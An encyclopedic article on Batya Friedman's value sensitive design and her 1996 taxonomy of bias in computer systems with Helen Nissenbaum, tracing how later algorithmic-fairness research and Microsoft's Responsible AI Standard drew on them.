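# Batya Friedman's influence on algorithmic fairness, responsible AI and values-in-design research

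## Who is Batya Friedman, and what is value sensitive design?

Batya Friedman (born 1957) is an emerita professor at the University of Washington's Information School. Her field is human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers and how to design systems for them. She is best known for an early analysis of bias in computer systems, published with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in 1996, and for leading the development of value sensitive design (VSD) from the mid-1990s. Researchers still cite the 1996 analysis in work on algorithmic fairness, which aims to detect, measure and reduce unfair treatment by automated systems. VSD is a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology.

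### Career

Friedman earned her bachelor's degree and doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman and Hendry name her mentors there as Elliot Turiel, a psychologist of moral development, and John Ogbu, an anthropologist. That training influenced value sensitive design (VSD). Friedman and Hendry trace VSD's roots to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human and machine agency and what each implies for moral responsibility. The paper ended by calling for empirical work on people's moral psychology, which is unusual for a paper about computer system design.

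She taught at Colby College in Maine during the 1990s. The name "value-sensitive design" dates from those years, when she used it as the title of a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they established the Value Sensitive Design Lab. In 2013 she became one of three founding co-directors of the university's Tech Policy Lab, with the law professor Ryan Calo and the computer security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno.

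In December 2023 Friedman told Justin Hendrix in *What Are We Building, and Why?* (2023) that she was "winding down on my career and stepping away from the university". Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in language technology, took over as co-director of the Tech Policy Lab on 1 January 2024, and Friedman planned to stay on as a mentor until the end of that summer, according to the lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). A funding sheet from the Tech Policy Lab (2025) and the lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (September 2026) both list her as emerita. She has left her university posts but still publishes and speaks in public. A second edition of her book with David Hendry came out in 2026, and the Value Sensitive Design Lab says 40% of the material is new.

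Professional bodies honoured her fairly late. She won a Social Impact Award from the main association for human-computer interaction in 2012 and became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2022. In December 2024 the University of Washington Information School (2024) announced that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, had given her a $50,000 award for VSD.

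### Values, stakeholders and tensions

Value sensitive design depends on what counts as a value. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017), Friedman, Hendry and Borning define values as the things that matter to people in their lives, and they concentrate on moral and ethical ones. Friedman, Kahn and Borning had used a broader definition in the 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, counting anything that a person or group considers important in life, including morning tea. In practice they too concentrated on values with ethical weight, and they gave designers a starting list of thirteen: privacy, autonomy, informed consent, trust, accountability, freedom from bias, human welfare, property, identity, calmness, courtesy, universal usability and environmental sustainability. They warned that the list was incomplete and that its entries overlap.

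VSD considers the values of both direct stakeholders, who use or operate a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but do not use it. The standard example is a hospital records system. Designers of these systems have often thought hard about the doctors, nurses and insurers who work with the records, and much less about the patients, whose privacy is at stake. The division is not based on rank or power, since an assembly-line worker may operate a machine but have no say over it. One person can also be both kinds of stakeholder, such as a city planner who runs a traffic simulation and has to live in the city that results.

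A widely used technology might affect almost anyone, so almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The 2017 survey adds that designers should explain why they included some groups and, equally important, why they left others out.

When a design involves several groups and several values, they conflict. VSD calls this a value tension, and it may arise within one person, between people or between institutions. Kahn, Friedman and others encountered one while studying whether a large screen showing a live outdoor scene could replace an office window. The direct stakeholders were the office workers, who might gain in health and mood. But the camera also showed people crossing the plaza outside, who had not agreed to be filmed. Because VSD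 counts such people as indirect stakeholders, the team went beyond heart rates and creativity tests, surveying 750 passers-by and interviewing 30 more. More women than men expressed concern about their privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them.

In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such a conflict as a constraint on the design, as an engineer treats weight or cost, and to look for a version that serves both sides tolerably. They admit that supporting one value sometimes simply hinders another, and for those cases they recommend a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders. They give no formula for weighing one value against another. They ask whether a moral value such as privacy should override a mere preference, but leave each project to decide.

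### Three investigations, and one browser

VSD organises the work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders and use philosophy to work out what the values at stake mean. In an empirical investigation, they use any social science method to study what people think and do, and how a design affects them. In a technical investigation, they either examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value or build a new one that supports it. Designers are meant to repeat the three investigations, using the results of each to revise the others.

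An early project on web browsers is an example of the loop. Friedman worked with Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and others on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of websites collecting identifying information did so without telling users or asking their consent, while 88% of users in a Harris poll wanted sites to ask.

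The team began with the concept. Informed consent has a long history in medicine and research, and they drew on sources such as the Belmont Report, a set of American principles for protecting human research subjects. From these they took five criteria for consent online:

- **Disclosure:** the user receives accurate information about likely benefits and harms.
- **Comprehension:** the user interprets that information correctly.
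- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces the choice.
- **Competence:** the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacities that consent requires.
- **Agreement:** the user has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

In the first technical investigation, the researchers used these criteria to judge successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer over five years, starting in 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for refusing them. But in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. When the browsers did disclose something, they left out the potential harms and benefits of accepting a particular cookie. Internet Explorer made users decline third-party cookies (those set by a site other than the one on the screen) one at a time. In *Cookies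 and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten specified six remaining problems and proposed design remedies.

The faults the team had found shaped their second technical investigation, in which they modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry whenever a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened information about that cookie and options for managing it. Users could notice cookies in their peripheral vision and act only when they wanted to.

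User trials during development, the empirical part of the project, then led the team to revise its concept of informed consent. Early versions had supported consent at the expense of usability. People who face constant requests over trivial matters, as with modern cookie banners, stop paying attention even when an important one arrives, and if the nuisance gets bad enough they accept or refuse everything automatically. So the researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their account of informed consent. This was the most instructive step in the project because a finding about users' patience changed the definition of a moral idea, a change the researchers could hardly have derived from the Belmont Report.

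Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, and it is convincing as one because they went from a philosophical definition of a value to working software and back to the definition. They report no figures on whether people using the modified browser understood cookies better or refused more of them. The project is therefore stronger evidence that VSD helps designers notice things than that it protected anyone.

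### Collaborators and students

VSD spread first through people who worked on it with Friedman. Kahn was a co-author from the start and brought the psychology, including studies of how children and adults treat robotic pets. Borning provided a harder test than the browser. He and his colleagues were building UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how a city will grow over twenty years or more under different policies, and its stakeholders disagreed about nearly everything, from property rights to walkable streets. The team committed the software to fairness, accountability and democracy, but left all other values to the stakeholders, who could choose indicators, such as acres of farmland lost, that measured what they cared about. This made the software harder to build, because modelling walking as fairly as driving required a finer spatial grid. Friedman and Hendry write in the 2019 preface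 that no other person has contributed as much to the method as Borning.

Hendry came to the University of Washington from the internet industry, where he had managed research on user interfaces. He worked with Friedman on the Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to think about values and stakeholders, and co-wrote both syntheses of the method with her, the 2017 survey and the book. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the same university, was an established professor when she began collaborating with Friedman. Together they devised data statements, a form of documentation for language datasets.

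In 2019 Friedman and Hendry named twenty former students and seven current ones who had contributed to VSD. The former students included Lynette Millett, the browser study's first author. Lisa Nathan, who wrote her dissertation at the lab, co-developed value scenarios, short narratives about how a technology might affect a society once it is widely used. In 2007 she and Friedman also began work on multi-lifespan design, for problems such as recovery from genocide that no one will solve within a single lifetime. Meg Young and Lassana Magassa, with Friedman, wrote the guide to Diverse Voices, a method in which panels from under-represented groups comment on draft technology policy. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025), the method influenced Washington State's revised principles for technology in the justice system. Two principles, on preserving human touch and on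 language access, were added after panels that included immigrants, rural residents and formerly incarcerated people.

Two younger students moved towards AI. Stephanie Ballard was the lead author of a 2019 paper on Judgment Call, a game that combines VSD with fiction writing to bring out ethical concerns about a technology. Nick Logler, who worked with Friedman on design toolkits and on the physical materials behind computing, finished his doctorate, became a postdoctoral scholar at the Tech Policy Lab and then took a job working on Google AI, according to a newsletter from the lab. The job announcement doesn't show whether he used VSD there.

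Caliskan fits neither group; she first knew Friedman's work as a reader. Around 2015, she noticed that translation software turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into English ones with male doctors and female nurses. She told Hendrix that when she looked for earlier studies, the 1996 paper was the only relevant work she found. She joined the University of Washington in 2021 and says she is now learning from Friedman how to bring VSD into her more technical work.

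### VSD among its neighbours

The idea that designers should attend to values predates Friedman's work, and she has never claimed it as her own. The 2006 chapter cites warnings from the computing pioneers Norbert Wiener in the 1950s and Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1970s, and names four research traditions from which VSD borrowed. Computer ethics analysed particular values, and social informatics studied technologies already in use. Research on computer-supported cooperative work designed tools for collaboration. Participatory design, which developed largely in Scandinavian workplaces, brought workers into the design of the systems they would use. It already had methods for reducing the imbalance of power between managers and staff, and VSD adopted some of its techniques.

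Friedman and colleagues list eight features of VSD and call the combination unique. Several of these features widen the older traditions. VSD starts early in a project, looks beyond the workplace, and covers all values of moral import, whereas participatory design had centred on participation and democracy. It also distinguishes ethical values from ease of use, since a system for catching benefit fraud can be easy to use and still intrude on applicants' privacy. VSD's more substantial additions are its three linked investigations and the standing it gives to indirect stakeholders. Participatory design works best when the people concerned are the future users and can take part in person, and neither was true of the passers-by on the plaza.

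The other two features are theoretical. The first is that technologies and people shape each other. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also open a paint tin, but it makes a poor ladle. Similarly, a shared calendar that shows everyone's appointments makes accountability easy and privacy difficult, but its actual effect depends on how people use it. The second, and the most open to dispute of all the features, is that certain values are universal although cultures express them differently. The 2006 chapter presents this as an empirical claim from psychology and anthropology. When Friedman and colleagues summarised the theory in 2017, they did not repeat the claim, and stressed how culture and context affect people's understanding of benefit and harm.

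Nissenbaum later developed her own programme, Values in Design. She had attended VSD's two founding workshops, in 1999 and 2000, and the lab lists her as a collaborator, but her programme is related to Friedman's rather than part of it. The same is true of the work of Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, whose group uses the term "design for values". According to van den Hoven, whose account the 2017 survey adopts, the approaches agree on four points: technology can embody values, it affects people in ways that are sometimes hard to see, thinking explicitly about those values matters morally, and designers should do so early.

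VSD shares much of its philosophy with similar approaches, so its distinctive contribution is mostly its tools. The 2017 survey describes fourteen methods that researchers had invented or substantially adapted for VSD, and the second edition of the book has twenty-two. VSD's own developers, Friedman and colleagues, consider it "arguably the most widely used" approach of its kind. The ideas spread in Europe largely through van den Hoven, whom Friedman and Hendry credit with building VSD into responsible innovation, a European effort to bring ethical and social concerns into research and development from the start. Alina Huldtgren, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Maaike Harbers were visiting scholars in Seattle and helped carry ideas between the lab and Delft.

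## How did the 1996 analysis of bias enter fairness research, and does it still hold?

Friedman and Nissenbaum began working on bias in the early 1990s and published "Bias in Computer Systems" in July 1996. The paper opens with the software that travel agents used to book flights. American Airlines and United Airlines owned the two dominant systems, and both systems ranked a connecting journey higher if one airline flew every leg. This put foreign airlines with no domestic American routes at a disadvantage. On a trip from Phoenix to London via New York, for example, they appeared lower on the list, even though the passenger had to change planes in New York either way. Agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so an airline with a low ranking could lose a lot of business.

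### What counts as bias

"Bias" can mean a morally neutral slant, such as a shopper's preference for unbruised fruit. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted a term with moral weight, so they called computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. They considered discrimination unfair if a system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". By this definition, software that marks down credit applicants with ethnic surnames is biased, but software that refuses credit to people who rarely pay their bills is not, because a lender has good reason to care about unpaid bills.

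Friedman and Nissenbaum require bias to be both systematic and unfair, and they illustrate each requirement with a case that fails it. Suppose a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, and her rating falls. She has suffered an injustice, but the system is unreliable rather than biased, because the glitch could have hit anybody and would not single her out again. The second case is the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War. A software error in its timekeeping made a Patriot battery less accurate the longer it ran, and the error contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran. The error was systematic, but it did not treat one group unfairly compared with another, so Friedman and Nissenbaum left it out of their analysis.

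They give no procedure for deciding which grounds are unreasonable.

### Sorting bias by its source

The authors examined 17 systems from fields including banking, medicine and law, mostly through published accounts, and sorted the instances of bias by where they came from. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who shape a system. Technical bias comes from technical constraints or choices. Emergent bias appears in use, when knowledge, users or values differ from those the designers had in mind. Each category has subtypes:

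| Category | Subtype | Example from the 1996 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preexisting | Individual | A client writes personal racial prejudice into the specification for loan software |
| Preexisting | Societal | Educational software appeals more to boys than to girls because of attitudes in the wider society |
| Technical | Computer tools | A small screen shows only a few flights at a time, so the ranking determines which airlines agents see |
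| Technical | Decontextualised algorithms | A program schedules planes for take-off by the alphabetical order of the airlines' names |
| Technical | Random number generation | A flawed generator, used to pick who receives a scarce drug, favours people near the end of the database |
| Technical | Formalisation of human constructs | A legal program advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law left no room for interpretation |
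| Emergent | New societal knowledge | A medical program for AIDS patients has no way of taking in new discoveries |
| Emergent | Mismatch in expertise | A cash machine with long written instructions stands in a neighbourhood where few people can read |
| Emergent | Mismatch in values | A mathematics game rewards competition, but the pupils come from a culture that favours cooperation |

The point of the sorting is practical. To catch preexisting bias, designers need to know about prejudice in the world as well as the specification in front of them. For technical bias they have to picture the algorithm in its setting. Emergent bias is the hardest, since it may not exist on the day the system ships. The authors advise designers to plan for likely changes of use and, where they can't, to state the uses for which the system is unsuitable. (Friedman's later data statements do something similar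 for language datasets.)

### The medical residency match

The paper's best worked example is the national match that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital posts. Students and programmes rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. Critics had made several complaints about the match, and Friedman and Nissenbaum reach a different verdict on each.

One complaint was that the algorithm favoured hospitals. Take two students and two programmes, each programme with a single place:

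| | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student I | Programme A | Programme B |
| Student II | Programme B | Programme A |
| Programme A | Student II | Student I |
| Programme B | Student I | Student II |

The algorithm first looked for pairs who had ranked each other first, but in this example there were none. It then looked for programmes whose first-choice student had ranked them second, and matched Programme A with Student II and Programme B with Student I. Both programmes got their first choice and both students got their second. If students and programmes swapped roles in the same procedure, Student I would go to Programme A and Student II to Programme B, and the students would get their first choices. Both results are stable, meaning that no student and programme would prefer each other to their assigned partners. The preferences alone therefore don't explain why the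 programmes, rather than the students, got their first choices.

Friedman and Nissenbaum call this preexisting bias. The match started in the 1950s with mechanical card sorting and moved to electronic processing in 1974, so giving hospitals priority was an institutional practice before it was part of a computer system.

Friedman and Nissenbaum classify the treatment of couples differently, as emergent bias, because a change in society exposed the problem. In the 1950s few women studied medicine, and few couples needed two posts in the same place. As more couples entered the match, the procedure put them at a disadvantage compared with single students.

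Rural hospitals also complained, because they regularly failed to fill their posts. Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count this pattern as bias. It is systematic, but they trace it to where students want to work and see nothing unfair in an algorithm that respects those wishes. This is their most useful verdict, because a purely statistical definition of bias would flag the rural shortage along with the other two cases.

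### A slow start

Friedman reprinted the paper as chapter 1 of a collection she edited for CSLI Publications, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology* (1997). Few people seem to have used the paper at first. She told Hendrix in 2023 that the journal "didn't quite know what to do with it", and that citations were slow to come but had grown enormously "over the last five to seven years". By her recollection, the rise began in about 2016 to 2018, which public events make plausible.

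In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against black defendants. According to *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020), the company replied that its predictions were about equally accurate across ethnic groups. The journalists answered that the software wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. By 2020, more than 1,000 academic papers had cited the ProPublica article. Researchers who joined the argument needed an account of what a biased system is, and the 1996 analysis already provided one.

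An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) says algorithmic bias had emerged as a "fully fledged academic endeavor" by the late 1990s, and then immediately discusses the 1996 paper. If Friedman remembers correctly, that date is far too early, because she said that she and Nissenbaum were "probably a little bit all by ourselves".

Caliskan searched for other earlier work and found none, which partly supports her claim. There may have been no such work on language technology, but Simon and colleagues cite research on discrimination in data mining from 2013 and a yearly meeting on fairness in machine learning from 2014.

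It is also unclear how much Caliskan's team took from the 1996 paper. They developed a method for measuring how closely a language system associates names with pleasant or unpleasant words. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) identify Caliskan's 2017 article with Bryson and Narayanan as one of the few that use "bias" neutrally, to mean prior knowledge, a sense Friedman and Nissenbaum had set aside. The 1996 paper therefore gave Caliskan's team a precedent more than a definition to work with.

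### What fairness research took, and what it left

In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) argued that most work on fairness in machine learning focused on one of the taxonomy's three kinds of bias, the preexisting bias that models inherit from their training data. They thought this was because a dataset lends itself to statistical analysis, whereas to find technical or emergent bias, researchers have to learn about the place where people use the system.

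To make technical bias easier to look for, they split it into four:

- **Measurement bias** enters when someone chooses a scale. Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a simple like or dislike, which changed how it represented viewers and what it recommended to them.
- **Modelling bias** comes from the choice of features and of the type of model, since every model compresses people and loses something.
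- **Label bias** arises when the outcome in the data is a stand-in for the real one, such as arrests for crimes.
- **Optimisation bias** follows from the choice of which errors to reduce. A court tool can aim for equal accuracy across groups or for equal rates of false alarms, and these goals can conflict.

They interpreted emergent bias as feedback. If police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, they find more crime in the places they patrol, and because of the new records they return there whatever the true crime rate is. This describes a real danger well, but it changes the 1996 category. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples, the software stays the same while society changes, or is used by people its designers hadn't expected. In a feedback loop, the software helps cause the change and then learns from the result.

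Simon and colleagues made the same complaint two years later. They wrote that fairness researchers often cited the VSD literature but used it piecemeal and neglected technical and emergent bias. They based the claim of neglect largely on Dobbe and colleagues, and neither group counted papers, so the claim is an informed impression that the second paper does little to confirm.

They describe a field in which researchers usually start from a mathematical measure of fairness and adjust the data, the algorithm or the output until the system satisfies it. Researchers had proposed more than twenty such measures within a few years, and the COMPAS dispute was over which of two to use. Under the 1996 definition, neither measure would settle the matter, because people would still have to argue about whether the grounds for a defendant's score were reasonable.

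Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over about ten years, and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those 155, 61 offered examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 treated bias purely as a quantity, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of retrieved images. Most of the 155 appeared after a widely cited 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues had criticised research on language technology for the same failing.

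The finding is well supported for technical research but weakly supported for FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where one would most expect careful definitions. Ghosh and Wilson's first search matched 545 FAccT papers, but only 19 remained when they required the search terms to appear in the title or abstract. Those 19 made up fewer than 3% of the 727 papers they screened. The rest came from large conferences on language processing, machine learning and AI.

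The papers also had a narrow focus. Of the 189, 151 considered gender, and 138 of those treated it as binary, often because the labelled datasets did. The focus on gender fits the complaint by Dobbe and colleagues, since gender stereotypes in text are a standard case of preexisting bias.

Ghosh and Wilson credit Friedman and Nissenbaum as the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly, but they prefer to separate bias from harm. They imagine a model that offers flu vaccine to older adults before younger ones. They write that this could be called age bias, but that treating everybody alike would be unfair to people at greater risk. A researcher using the 1996 definition wouldn't need to separate bias from harm here, because vulnerability to flu is a reasonable ground for going first and the model therefore isn't biased.

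### Do the categories still work?

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) tests the taxonomy on Street Bump, an app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent in more reports. This could be preexisting bias, because the inequality was there before the app; technical bias, because the app needed sensors that only some phones had; or emergent bias, because the designers expected users to have equipment that many residents lacked. Stinson finds it "hard to say" which, and concludes that the taxonomy is a good starting point but too coarse for current debates.

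The residency match also contained more than one kind of bias, but each kind was the subject of a separate complaint, whereas Street Bump has a single fault that fits all three categories. Dobbe and colleagues classed arrest records as technical bias, but the records also fit preexisting bias, because skewed policing is older than any software trained on them. The categories are more useful for deciding what to ask about a system than for classifying its faults.

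Stinson proposes asking separately where in a system the bias occurs and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Possible locations include the choice of problem, the data, the algorithm, the model and the way people use it. These categories locate a fault more precisely than the 1996 scheme does, but they are less useful for explaining how a fault arises when society changes and the system doesn't.

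Stinson's other main example supports the 1996 paper. During the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Friedman and Nissenbaum had used alphabetical order as an example of an algorithm that looks neutral until someone uses it to distribute something scarce. Stinson cites the 2000 US census, in which 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white. She also describes supervising an exam where alphabetical order had put about 80 students in one room, all but one of them Asian. This was not unfair, because every room had the same desks and light.

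Stinson and Friedman differ on blame. Stinson thinks the Toronto case may fall in a grey area, because it is hard to say whether the school boards should have foreseen the problem. Friedman told Hendrix that an engineer who now builds a system to show the first 20 names of an alphabetical list, such as a list of patients waiting for organs, would be negligent, because the profession has known about the problem for decades. The two views may differ only because the school boards were not engineers.

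Researchers still apply the categories, coarse or not, to new material. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses all three to explain how AI can misjudge when an artwork was made. Preexisting bias comes from the history of collecting, which determined what museums own and have digitised. Technical bias enters when someone turns an uncertain date or a loose period label into a training target. Emergent bias appears when a model trained on one institution's holdings is used on objects from elsewhere. The categories are easy to tell apart here, perhaps because they follow the order in which the work is done.

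A more basic objection is that bias is the wrong concept for language models. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim of bias depends on a standard. They accept the concept for systems that make decisions, where a law or a benchmark supplies that standard from outside. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with an essay, in their view, there is no decision to audit and no agreed correct output to deviate from. They suggest instead describing a model's positionality, the particular standpoint from which its text comes. The training text, fine-tuning, hidden instructions and the conversation itself each add a layer to that standpoint. At each layer, one can compare what the makers intended with what resulted. For example, the people who filtered one large collection of web text meant to remove harmful material but also removed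 African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people.

That example slightly weakens Murray-Rust and colleagues' case, because Friedman and Nissenbaum could easily have called it technical bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed freedom from bias as a standard for "systems in use in society", and looked for someone who loses a good or suffers a bad outcome, which doesn't require a neutral output for comparison. On that view, a language model's bias depends on its use. It may be biased when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when a novelist uses it to draft dialogue. But Murray-Rust and colleagues are right that the "unreasonable grounds" in the definition also require a standard, and in much everyday use of chatbots nobody has agreed on one.

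An experiment on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes the difficulty concrete. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of symptoms and had it assign each one to "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". For the combined type of ADHD, 93% of the gendered answers were "women". When they replaced the two words with typical first names, the female share fell to 61%. Is 61% biased? Measured against an even split, it leans towards women. In the Dutch clinical sample that the researchers used as their reference, 61% of patients with that type were women, so by that standard it is almost exactly right. Older studies report more men than women with ADHD, and by their figures it is badly off. (The order of the options may also have affected the answers, because "women" always came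 before "men" but the male name always came before the female one.)

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan cite the three categories as background but do not sort their results by them. They write that turning such distinctions into measurements "remains a persistent challenge". *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) gives little help with that, because it has a definition, a set of categories and some sound advice, but no test that a researcher could run on a model. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) is therefore generous in crediting Friedman and her colleagues with "methods to identify biases".

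Friedman told Hendrix that the three categories had "stood the test of time" and were still useful to people working on generative AI. Later in the conversation she raised a concern about language models, that people who use the same few systems for everyday writing may come to write, and eventually think, more alike. She called that a separate question from bias, though perhaps a related one.

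## Has value sensitive design changed company practice and engineering teaching?

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a company using VSD. In June 2022 it published version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the rules its teams follow when they build AI systems, and that December it published the *Responsible AI Standard Reference Guide*, an annotated list of the research behind them. According to the guide's entry on Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book, VSD's stakeholder analysis "provided a structure" for the company's Responsible AI Impact Assessment, and the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders informed the prompts that teams use to fill it in. Some of the guide's 22 entries are vague (two pieces by Eric Horvitz, one of them co-written, "broadly informed" the company's approach), but readers can check this one against the assessment form.

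### Filling in Microsoft's form

Microsoft (2022) explains the assessment with an invented system called HEROS, which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds. The product team first describes each intended use by stating who will use the system, for what and where. It then fills in a table for each use, with columns for stakeholders, potential benefits and potential harms.

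The team finds stakeholders by trying to name at least one group for each of ten prompts. Six prompts cover direct stakeholders: end users, people the system evaluates, owners, builders, overseers and malicious actors such as hackers. The other four cover indirect stakeholders: communities, bystanders, people connected to another stakeholder (such as relatives), and regulators or civil society groups.

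In the example, one team member suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague objects that staff operate the system, so the team writes down "hospital staff". The team lists patients under the next prompt, as people the system evaluates, and splits them into emergency and scheduled surgery patients because the predictions may be less accurate in emergencies. It leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the system, on the grounds that the finished product can't affect them. That decision is questionable, because Microsoft's own definition of direct stakeholders includes data subjects, and former patients may care what happens to their records.

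The team then considers one group at a time. Scheduled surgery patients benefit from knowing roughly how long they will stay in hospital, so they can arrange childcare. To find harms, the team uses another set of prompts, organised by Microsoft's AI principles. If the system allocates beds without human approval, a wrong prediction could cut a patient's recovery short. Under the fairness principle, Microsoft points out that people on low incomes may have a history of short stays for financial reasons, so the system may predict short stays for them even when they are severely ill. Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this preexisting bias.

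In the blank template, Microsoft (2022) has teams copy the harms into a second table, match them to goals in the Standard where they can, and sketch a mitigation for each harm. The manager in charge of the product must confirm, at a minimum, that the assessment is complete, and the team must review it at least once a year. A team must also tell the company's Office of Responsible AI about any use that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten human rights. In the example, the HEROS team reports all its uses.

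### What Microsoft kept and left out

Microsoft kept VSD's practice of having designers consider people who never operate the system, but it classifies some of them differently. Patients are indirect stakeholders in VSD's standard hospital example but direct stakeholders in Microsoft's, because the system makes predictions about them. The difference matters little in practice, since Microsoft tells teams that the category is "not necessarily important" as long as the prompts bring up a wide range of people, and patients get their own row in the table.

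The template's larger omission is that it has no space for values. *About VSD* distinguishes between the values of designers, the values a technology explicitly supports and the values of stakeholders, and the template asks for none of these. Teams look for harms based on Microsoft's principles, so if a group cares most about something outside those principles, it will be considered only if someone taking part thinks of it.

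The form also doesn't require anyone to talk to the stakeholders. Microsoft mentions focus groups, surveys and shadowing, but as evidence that a system is fit for its purpose, and it also accepts marketing reports. The form has no step for addressing value tensions either, so a team can record that hospital managers gain from faster turnover and that patients lose recovery time without working out what to do about the conflict. In VSD's terms, Microsoft adopted part of the conceptual investigation and made the empirical investigation optional.

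It is less certain that teams still fill in the stakeholder table. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists impact assessments among the company's ways of identifying risks, alongside threat modelling, customer feedback and red teaming (simulated attacks on a system). Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced that Microsoft had re-engineered the whole Standard. The new version has separate requirements for AI models, platform services and applications, with extra ones for cases such as AI agents. The first core requirement for each type is to "know" the technology by working out which capabilities or uses call for further risk assessment. A stakeholder table would fit there, but Microsoft's description doesn't mention one.

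If the table did survive, it could influence many products. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and more than 450 sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026.

### Data statements

Microsoft's list includes a second work by Friedman, the 2018 paper in which she and Bender proposed data statements. A data statement records why the curators of a language dataset chose its texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, and who the speakers or writers were, including their age, gender, ethnicity and first language. It gives similar details about the annotators, who labelled the data. It also covers the setting (such as the time, place, intended audience and whether the language was spoken or written), the genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings.

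These details help identify two of the three kinds of bias in the 1996 taxonomy. Information about writers and annotators helps a developer spot preexisting bias, such as when annotators who don't speak a dialect label ordinary remarks in it as offensive. Information about speakers helps with emergent bias. If a care home wants to use a speech system trained on young adults, both the home and the developer can see the mismatch from the data statement. A data statement is less helpful for technical bias that enters later, such as through the choice of which errors a model should minimise.

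Microsoft's Standard requires teams to document their training and testing data, but it doesn't require data statements. Microsoft calls Bender and Friedman's format "one way" to document language data. The alternatives it lists are the Data Nutrition Project's label and *Datasheets for Datasets*, a general-purpose template by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The listing shows that the people who wrote the policy knew about data statements, but not how many datasets have one.

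### Toolkits, a guide and a standard

In November 2016, 41 researchers met for a week in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to set an agenda for the next decade of VSD. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) presents the agenda. One challenge was getting professionals and industry to adopt VSD. The group working on it called for guidelines for every stage of system design, a better fit with existing engineering methods, and clear roles within organisations. They also asked whether a company might need a "chief value officer".

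Toolkits are one possible way to bring value sensitive design (VSD) into company practice. They are usually card decks, worksheets or websites that prompt developers to consider ethical questions. One example is Microsoft's Judgment Call, a game co-created by Friedman's former student Ballard. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examined how well such toolkits support VSD. The researchers narrowed 63 toolkits down to two that were recently in use, aimed at technical staff and similar enough to compare. These were Nokia's AI Design toolkit and MIT's AI Blindspots cards. Two of the four researchers worked at Nokia Bell Labs, though the team removed the creators' names from the copy of the Nokia toolkit shown to participants.

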